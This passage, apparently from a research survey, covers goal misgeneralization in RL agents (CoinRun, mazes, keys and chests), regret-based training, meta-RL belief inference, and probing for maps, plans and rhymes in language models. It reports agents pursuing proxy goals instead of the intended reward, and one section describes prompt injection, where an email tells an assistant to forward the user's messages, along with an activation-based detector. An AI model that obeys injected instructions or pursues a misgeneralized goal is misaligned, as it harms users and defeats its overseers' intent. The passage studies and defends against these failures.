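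Another difference is that the maze and Sokoban studies examined activations, not weights. They recorded what a network computed in a particular situation, such as when the cheese was in one place or a box was about to move left. They then changed those activations in the same network and checked what the agent did, so they did not need a code shared by all networks. The small networks in the experiment also only sorted points and did not act in an environment or choose between ways of reaching an outcome, so it is doubtful that their tasks were goals in the sense that matters for an agent.

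Multiple realizability still limits how far a finding generalizes. Knowing that channel 55 tracks the cheese in one maze network does not tell a researcher which channel to read in another. How much the underlying mechanism varies is an empirical question, and the Sokoban results suggest that it can vary quite little. The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found extension kernels and mutual suppression in four other networks trained from different random starting points. This is a weak test of generality, because the networks had the same architecture and training task. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different, non-recurrent architecture.

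Rajcic and Søgaard also make an argument that better probes would not resolve. In their example, a mouse may search for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow, so its surroundings help determine what it is searching for. They also cite research on mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task without explicitly representing the goal. The Sokoban network may work similarly, keeping a detailed record of what remains to be done while its goal exists only in how its weights produce that record.

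The doubt about the robot's blue doors also applies to the maze solver's channels. If every yellow object in its mazes were cheese, an agent that sought cheese and one that sought yellow objects could have the same channels and respond the same way to every edit.

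## Experiments in which the environment changes after training

A maze with a yellow object that is not cheese would show whether an agent seeks cheese or yellow things. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this kind by the team that trained the maze network. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where the red line lay on the way to the gem. During training the target had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward could not distinguish between the two features.

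### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known experiment of this type uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles that kill it on contact. It earns a reward only for collecting a coin, which lies at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network agent on 100,000 game levels for 200 million steps, always with a coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still collected many coins because they lay in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's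 skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward during training could not have prevented this, because every run that reached the end of the level also got the coin. The agent therefore learned whichever goal was easier to learn with this network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the stand-in goal when it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the real goal.

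When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the corner region in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variety that works in one game is therefore a poor guide to how much another game needs.

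Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of a path: either an agent pursuing some reward produced it, or a device with a fixed table of responses did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the true reward is low but the first explanation fits better. They tested this on artificial paths in a gridworld. A path that led efficiently to the target's old location had a probability of over 99.9% of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also uses only behaviour, so a high probability does not imply that the network has an internal record of its goal.

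They did examine one internal quantity, the critic's estimate of future reward. The critic is one of the network's two outputs, and it guides the training of the other, the actor, which chooses actions. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. Predicting the agent's behavior from the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer, as happened with the chess network's estimate of who would win.

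### Choosing training levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how many unusual levels are enough to correct the goal, and whether a training method can find them by itself. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the rival goal perfectly there and still lose reward. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing, and the reward is scaled so that the best possible total is 1. An agent that pursues the rival goal everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the agent with the wrong goal. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, ordinary training isn't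 guaranteed to remove the wrong goal.

The alternative is to train against an adversary that searches for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best policy would. The agent is then trained to minimize its worst-case regret. If it ignores the coin, the adversary can keep choosing levels where the coin is elsewhere, so high returns on other levels can't offset its failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mixture of levels available to the adversary, if the agent can observe the whole level.

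In the delivery robot example, such an adversary would search for buildings where deliveries go badly. It could find one where the blue door leads to a cupboard, even if no researcher had suspected that door colour mattered. The method still needs a simulator that can produce such a building and a reward that is correct in that building.

The researchers compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two practical approximations. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. PLR and ACCEL each used either the exact regret, computed by solving the level, or an estimate based on the best score any version of the agent had achieved on it.

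The experiments used three mazes. In the first, the cheese is usually in a corner, and the rival goal is the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the rival goal is the dish. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests, but may learn to collect keys for their own sake. The share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the rival one ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

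| Environment | Ordinary training fails below about | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | All versions work at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | Most versions work at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | 10% | ACCEL works at every share above zero with exact regret, but does worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With estimated regret, it may have done poorly in the third environment because an agent rarely gets a high score by chance on a level with many keys and few chests, so the best score so far underestimates what is possible. The adversary would then pass over the levels that would correct the goal. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented the failure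 only if its edits could create some.

Using regret as the adversary's objective also matters. When an adversary selected mazes only for low agent scores, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes it stored, and the agent learned almost nothing.

The learned goal also depended on how the network's input was encoded. The dish appeared in six of the network's input channels and the cheese in only one. When the researchers gave the dish a single channel as well, even ordinary training became fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels, although the mazes and rewards had not changed. Longer training helped less. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually corrected the goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps.

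All these results are average scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that the failing agents scored well on the rival goal, so incompetence does not explain their failures, but they did not examine the agents' activations. Their maps of performance by cheese position also show positions where agents still perform poorly after regret-based training.

### Agents built to infer their context

The CoinRun agent had no memory and did not receive the reward as an input, so after training it could not detect that it had missed a reward by passing the coin. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents that can detect this, by having each one practise on many related tasks without being told which one it is in. The agent therefore has to learn to work out the task from experience.

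*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent network that receives, at each step, the observation, its previous action, the reward and a signal marking the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. After training, the network adapts only through changes in its activations.

The researchers tested the network on slot machines with unknown payout rates. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, it won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for an approximation to the ideal Bayesian strategy. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the approximation. The same network matched the approximation when the researchers trained it to copy that strategy's choices, so the shortfall came from reinforcement learning and not from what the network could store.

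Whereas RL² leaves the network to organise its own memory, *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gave the agent an explicit belief about the task. A recurrent encoder turns the history into a probability distribution over $m$, a small set of numbers that represents the task. A decoder must use $m$ to predict states and rewards, including future ones, which trains the encoder to keep information that distinguishes tasks. The policy receives the current state and the whole distribution, so it can act differently when the agent is uncertain about the task. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such designs task-inference methods.

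In one of their tests, the agent starts in the corner of a small grid and must find a goal hidden somewhere in a marked area. Suppose ten squares are possible. An ideal search goes as follows:

1. The belief gives each of the ten squares a probability of 1/10, and the policy heads for one from which it can easily sweep the others.
2. The agent enters the square and receives no reward. The probability of that square drops to zero, and each of the remaining nine rises to 1/9.
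3. The policy moves to a neighbouring square that is still possible, without going back over ground it has ruled out.
4. A reward arrives, and the belief concentrates on the current square.
5. The next episode puts the agent back at the start but keeps the belief, so the agent walks directly to the goal.

From the second episode on, an agent that follows this procedure performs as well as one that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. In a common shortcut called posterior sampling, the agent picks one possible square at random, walks there as if the goal were certain to be there, and then picks another. This agent wastes steps revisiting squares and needed six episodes to reach the same level. PEARL, which Kate Rakelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, also infers a hidden task variable but explores by posterior sampling.

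In these designs, the inferred variable covers the reward as well as the layout, so the goal is part of the context. This lets the agent correct a wrong goal, which the CoinRun agent could not do. But the agent can do this only while it keeps receiving rewards after training, and only if its training included tasks in which the candidate goals differed.

### Comparing learned memories with ideal beliefs

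In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether an agent's memory works like a Bayesian belief. They used ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks for which they could compute the ideal solution. The trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. Because good performance does not show that the memory works like a Bayesian belief, the researchers also trained one small network to translate the agent's memory states into ideal belief states and another to translate in the opposite direction. For each direction, they checked whether the translated state was close to the real one and produced the same output.

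Mikulik and colleagues found that translating the network's states into the ideal agent's states worked very well, but translating in the other direction sometimes failed. Running the network from translated states could give noticeably different outputs. This is probably because the networks had kept distinctions they did not need, along with enough information to act well. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias and every bias is equally likely at first. The ideal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the counts matter, and it predicts heads with probability 3/5 in both cases. A recurrent network may reach a different memory state for each order, so no single translation of the ideal state can match both.

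Translation has the same weakness as probing, because it can also work on untrained networks. In the slot-machine tasks, the researchers could often translate the memories of untrained networks into ideal beliefs with about the same accuracy as they could for trained networks.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used the same comparison to test whether training an agent to predict improves its memory. They trained one agent's memory to predict the next observation and reward, and trained its policy on reward. The other was an RL² agent with the same architecture apart from the prediction outputs. On most tasks both agents scored close to the ideal, but the predictive agent's memory matched the ideal belief states more closely.

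### Contexts outside the training range

Even a perfect Bayesian agent is optimal only for the range of tasks it expects. Its updates can never raise a probability that starts at zero, so a robot whose belief covers only buildings A and B can't come to believe that it is in C, whatever its camera records. A trained network placed in C will still form some belief, but the theory no longer predicts whether that belief will be useful.

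Kuo and colleagues tested a mild change of this sort. In their task, an agent chooses between two doors, losing 100 points if it finds a tiger and gaining 10 if it finds treasure. It can first listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point, and the tiger sometimes changes doors. The researchers trained agents with listening that was correct 70% of the time, then raised this to 80%. Without further training, the predictive agent scored −15.94 on average, close to the best possible, and the RL² agent scored −25.56. It is unclear whether the predictive agent adjusted to the change. Starting from even odds, one correct report should now raise its confidence in the tiger's location to 80%, rather than the 70% given by the old rule. An agent could do fairly well by applying the old rule to the more accurate reports, and the researchers did not measure which rule the predictive agent used.

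They also trained agents on a task in which the winning option was always among the first five, then moved it to the next five. The predictive agent learned the new version faster, but it did so through further training, so the experiment is better evidence about learning new weights than about adapting with the old ones.

Mistakes about context can be expensive in long tasks. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the difference in value, within the agent's learned model, between using an inferred task and using the true one:

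$$\text{difference} \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are the errors that the inference causes in predicted rewards and next states, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If both errors are 0.01 and the largest reward is 1, the bound on the loss is 1 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 100 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. Actual losses may be much smaller, but with the larger $\gamma$ the same errors can reduce reward over many more steps.

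### Three failures that look alike

When an agent performs poorly after its environment changes, it may have failed to detect the change, detected it but not used that information, or used the information to pursue the wrong goal.

**The agent does not detect the change.** *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how agents that learn from recorded data can fail in this way. The recordings reflect the habits of whoever collected them, and the agent may learn to identify tasks from those habits. For example, if a cautious operator drove a robot in building A and a hasty one drove it in building B, the robot's memory could separate the buildings perfectly by speed in the recordings but fail to do so once the robot drives itself. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization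 in Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in agents that plan by imagining states to aim for. Most of them could not recognise when an imagined state was unreachable, and performance improved once Zhao trained a separate evaluator to reject such targets.

**The network registers the change but does not use it.** Kuo and colleagues' version of the slot-machine problem has ten ordinary options, one of which pays 5 while the rest pay 1. An eleventh option pays little, but the amount identifies the winner, so a payment of 0.3 means option three. The RL² agent learned to try the eleventh option first, but then did not consistently choose the option it identified. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agent failed to use this information or lost it from memory before its next choice. Memory loss is a serious possibility, because the agent's memory matched the ideal belief poorly.

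**An agent can adapt to a changed environment while pursuing the wrong goal.** Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent found the keys in their new positions and made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. A good representation of context makes adaptation more competent, but whether that is safe depends on the goal. A more accurate record of the maze would have helped this agent collect surplus keys faster.

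Measurements inside the network could separate the three cases:

| Failure | Is the new context readable? | Does patching it change actions? | What do the changed actions achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not registered | No | There is no record to patch | Not applicable |
| Registered but not used | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Used for the wrong goal | Yes | Yes | They serve the rival goal |

Researchers would have to take these measurements after the change, in environments where the two goals call for different actions. Otherwise the last column would be the same for both goals.

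Few studies have done even part of this. Yamin and colleagues probed for the context but did not patch it. Mikulik and colleagues ran networks from translated memory states, but only on the kinds of task used in training. Langosco and colleagues changed the environment and read the critic, but did not establish whether the network had detected the coin at all. Researchers have examined the maze network most fully. They both read and edited its representation of the cheese's location when the cheese was in new places, and a follow-up traced the network's tendency to head for the corner where the cheese was in training to a later layer.

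## Experiments on goals, tasks and plans inside language models

Training fixed the goals of the maze and coin agents in their weights, but a language model receives many of its goals in the prompt. With the same weights, it will translate a letter in one conversation and correct a program in the next, so what causes the difference must show up in its activations. A goal given in the prompt should be easier to find than one learned in training, because researchers can change the instruction, keep everything else the same and compare the activations.

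### Moving a task from one prompt to another

In 2023, two groups showed that activations can carry a task from one prompt to another. Suppose a prompt contains the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by "tall →". A capable language model answers "short", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Roee Hendel and colleagues saved the activations at the final arrow in a middle layer, which they called a task vector, and copied them into a run with no examples in its prompt, only something like "fast →". The model then tended to answer "slow". Eric Todd and colleagues built a "function vector" from the average outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Adding it to the activations could make a model produce an opposite even after an ordinary sentence.

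Copying these vectors produces the predicted behaviour on new words, which shows that the model uses them. But each task only turns one word or phrase into another. The vector selects a rule for the next answer, which is much less than keeping a model working towards an outcome over many steps.

### Detecting a task that came from a document

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. The model may carry out the sender's instruction, a security problem known as prompt injection. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, call the departure from the user's request "task drift" and look for it as follows:

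1. Run the model on the user's request alone and record the activations at the last token.
2. Run it on the request and the document together, and record them again.
3. Subtract the first set from the second. The result is the activation delta.
4. Use a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to judge from the delta whether the document contains an inserted task.

The subtraction provides a baseline for each request, so one classifier can work on requests that were not in its training data. In the main experiments, the researchers also put each prompt in a template that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, but found the template may not be necessary.

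The classifiers' training documents contained inserted trivia questions and everyday instructions. The test documents contained programming tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A linear classifier reached an AUC above 0.99 on all six language models tested. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen document with an inserted task a higher score than a randomly chosen document without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

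The delta seems to partly reflect how the model treats a sentence, not just whether the wording is suspicious. The classifier flagged questions phrased as direct instructions more often than the same questions occurring naturally in the text. The signal also became much weaker when the prompt included a warning that the text contained instructions to ignore.

The classifier detects that a task has been added, but doesn't identify the task. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted jailbreaks as inserted tasks whether or not they would have succeeded, so a high score doesn't mean that the model was about to follow the inserted task. A fixed test set can't show how the method performs against attackers who adapt to it. A later public contest, LLMail-Inject, used the method as one of several defences for a simulated email assistant and collected more than 200,000 distinct attacks from 839 participants.

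### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues examined the behaviour and activations of GPT-OSS-20B on a task that takes many steps. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers gave the model a grid as text, with symbols for the agent, the goal square, walls and open squares, and asked it for the next move on a shortest path to the goal. The grids ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 squares and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids.

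The researchers showed the model the whole grid before every move because it did badly when part of the grid was hidden. In those cases it revisited the same places and entered known dead ends, even though it had the full history of its moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, had the same problems. The reasoning text was mostly about the next step and almost never mentioned earlier ones. The main experiments therefore test how a model represents a situation it can read in full, whereas the theorems on memory concern situations that an agent has to infer.

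In the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore had no general preference for a direction or corner, unlike the agent that had learned to head for the top right.

The model did sometimes pick up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those attempts, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

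Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt may conflict with an association from training, since keys usually bring progress in games. If so, a learned goal is competing with the given one. A simpler explanation is that the model gives too much weight to the prompt's instructions, which describe keys and doors at length and stress that the agent must collect the key before it can open a door. This would produce the same mistakes without any association from training. Rewriting the prompt so that it barely mentions keys would help to separate the two explanations.

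### Decoding the model's map

To find out what the model represented about the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every square produced a map of the grid. For 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

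The design of the linear probe makes this conclusion doubtful. If $h$ is the activation vector and $(x, y)$ the square in question, the probe's score for "goal" has the form

$$s(x,y) = w \cdot h + ax + by + c.$$

The activations add the same amount, $w \cdot h$, to every square's score, so the probe ranks the squares in the same order in every grid. It cannot identify the goal square, even if the network stores the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible way. Training a separate linear probe for each square, as researchers did for Othello, would be a fairer test.

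The 75.7% is also hard to interpret. The example grids have walls all around the edge. In an 11-by-11 grid with no other walls, someone could get 119 of the 121 squares right without examining the network, by guessing "wall" at the edge and "open" everywhere else. The probe scored lower partly because the researchers trained it on extra examples of rare squares, which led it to label several squares around the agent and the goal as containing them. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's locations are more informative. The square it rated most likely for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in 15-by-15 grids, so the activations contain the approximate locations of both.

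After the model finished reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the model reorganises its activations around choosing a move, so less of the layout can be read from them.

### Comparing the moves with the map

Some of the model's wrong moves may result from errors in its map of the grid. For example, if the goal is directly above the agent but the decoded map puts it one column further left, only "up" is correct on the true grid, while "left" is also correct on the decoded map. The error in the map could then explain a move to the left. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures may come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

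The table shows the results by wall density, which runs from 0 for an open room to 1 for a maze without loops.

| Wall density | Moves correct on true grid (%) | Moves correct on decoded map (%) | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
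| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

The map explains the largest share of mistakes in fairly open grids. Mistakes are rare there, and two of the four directions are often correct, so many wrong moves would fit a slightly shifted map by chance. The map explains the smallest share in the densest mazes, where a third of the moves are wrong.

The moves also fit the true grid better than the decoded map at almost every density. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were correct on the true grid. If the model navigated by the decoded map, we would expect its moves to fit that map better than the true grid. More likely, the map is a less precise copy of information that the model holds elsewhere, for instance in the activations at the grid's tokens, which it can consult again while it reasons.

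The researchers attribute part of the mismatch to the way they reduced the model's uncertainty to one location each for the agent and the goal. When they accepted any move that was correct for one of several likely locations, the decoded maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. However, accepting more locations makes more moves count as correct, so this score would rise even for a model that didn't plan under uncertainty.

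### Decoding a plan in one step

Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. Their decoder had ten slots, one for each future move. Every slot received the same three activation vectors, and none received the others' predictions. They kept the predictions separate because routes through a grid tend to continue in the same direction, so a decoder that had already predicted "up, up" could predict a third "up" without finding it in the activations. They also varied the decoder's size. If the decoder were solving the maze itself, larger versions should have done consistently better, but the two-layer version generally did better than the four-layer one.

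This decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using the earlier activations, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% ($0.25^5$) for random guessing. From five moves onwards, the earlier activations gave better predictions than the later ones. The researchers infer that reasoning makes the model's representation of the next move more precise at the expense of the longer route.

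Random guessing is a weak baseline for long routes. If the activations show only that the goal lies upwards, the decoder can predict "up" independently for all ten slots and often match a long straight stretch. Repeating the predicted first move would be a better baseline. The improvement after reasoning may also come from the decoder recovering a choice already stated in the text, since the model has usually settled on a move in its written reasoning by then.

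### Why patching left the question open

To test whether the model uses the information that the probes recovered, the researchers paired 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no correct move in common. They copied activations from one run into the other at the grid's tokens, at the changed squares alone, or just before or after the reasoning. Copying only layer 7, 15 or 23 never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs with grids that called for the same move, copying left the move unchanged, so the procedure did not simply disrupt the model.

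The successful edits don't show that the model uses the record the probe found. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid's tokens is almost the same as replacing the grid in the prompt, and replacing them all just before the answer is close to copying the answer. The failed edits don't show that the record is unused either, because the model may hold the same information in several layers and restore what a narrow edit removes. The researchers tested three layers individually and then all layers together, but no smaller groups of several layers. The map and the plan can be read from the activations to some degree, but it remains unproven that the model uses them.

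Even a successful edit of the map would have changed only the target's location, as in the maze experiments. To test whether the model represents the goal it was given, researchers could keep the grid the same and change the instruction, for example from "reach G" to "reach K". They could then look for activations that differ between the two runs and copy them from one run to the other.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

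The best evidence that language models work towards a later point in their output comes from poetry. In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's computation into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

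When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit". The earlier words changed as well, because "like a" leads naturally to an animal but not to a habit. They also injected features for a chosen word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the model ended its line with that word, often after writing words that led sensibly to it. The edits worked only when they were made at the line break.

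This experiment comes closer than the maze experiments to changing what a network works towards without changing its situation. The first line stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote towards a different ending. But the ending is only one word, and the effect lasts for one line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some of these features or the model does not always plan.

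### How widespread planning is

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require evidence of planning to include an internal representation that causes the model to write a later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). They argue that decoding a future word is not enough. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can probably predict many later numbers, but the model needn't have planned any of them.

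They tested this on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must in some sense have "accountant" ready, which requires planning only one word ahead. Only the version with 14 billion parameters produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for the coming noun were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Multiplying the features' activations by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these smaller models seem to have a weak form of the same mechanism.

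In couplets, the larger Qwen models showed forward but little backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. About 40% of the second lines then had the new rhyme, compared with the usual rhyming rate of about 60%. But this did not make the words before the rhyme fit it better. When they removed the final word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, the model was as likely to produce it after the original wording as after the altered wording.

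In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and the researchers concluded that the model had improvised. The same model sometimes planned when writing code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens before the digit appeared. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even between neighbouring tokens.

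By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe such planning as universal. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they steered at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme, the rhyme of the second line shifted in every model. They also tested whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme:

1. The model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "brick", for example with "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
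2. The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick".
3. The model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with no sign that it belongs to a poem.
4. If words that rhyme with "brick" appear more often than they would by chance, the earlier words have made the rhyme more likely.

All 23 models passed this test, the larger ones more clearly. However, most of the preparation for the rhyme may happen at the word just before it. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads, which usually mattered towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features that prepare short phrases, such as one for "night" that is active before "in the night". A model that prepares its rhyme only over the last three words would satisfy the weaker account of planning but not the stronger one.

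The strength of the evidence for a plan also depends on where researchers steer. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so changing the activations at that word may just change the model's record of it, much as editing the prompt would. An effect at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because the line break has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect in only two of the models that Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

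Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break more closely in three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the next few words. They then copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme into Gemma-3-27B. Copying them at the line break in layer 33 made the model produce the other rhyme 63% of the time. Copying them at the last word before the line break worked in earlier layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, as if the information about the rhyme had moved from that word to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of this information. When they patched only the path from the last word through these heads to the line break, the model still produced the other rhyme 57% of the time.

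In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the probe could read the information at the line break, but patching there had almost no effect, so the models clearly weren't using it at that position. They kept drawing on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of rhymes for the main patching test, so the 63% is imprecise (95% interval 48% to 78%), but the difference between the models was much larger than this uncertainty.

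The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most models carry the required rhyme forward and can prepare for it shortly before the end of the line. Fewer show a plan at the line break, and size alone doesn't determine which ones do, since Gemma-2-9B shows one and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as input for the next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, mistakes included, which might encourage planning. The models in these studies are also far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results don't establish an upper limit on how far ahead a language model can plan.

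### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal estimate of how well a model is doing as it solves mathematics problems and other tasks. They define the value of a partly written answer, $V(s_t)$, as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. They trained a probe to predict this value from one layer's activations, then removed the inputs it weighted least. The probe stayed about as accurate with fewer than 1% of the activations, and they call the neurons that remained "value neurons".

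A second probe predicts how much each new paragraph changes the model's chances:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is almost exactly 1. Suppose the model solves a problem in two out of ten continuations before a paragraph and in seven out of ten after it. Then $\delta_t$ is about 0.5. The researchers call the activations that predict $\delta_t$ "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. One of them peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made an error.

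Before the model had written anything, value neurons predicted modestly well whether it would solve a problem, with an average AUC of 0.67. The length of the question alone gave 0.62, so the neurons may partly track how difficult a problem looks. After the model had finished its answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8. The dopamine probe was also useful for guiding the model's reasoning. When Xu and colleagues had a model write four versions of each step and keep the one that this probe scored highest, accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when they chose a version at random.

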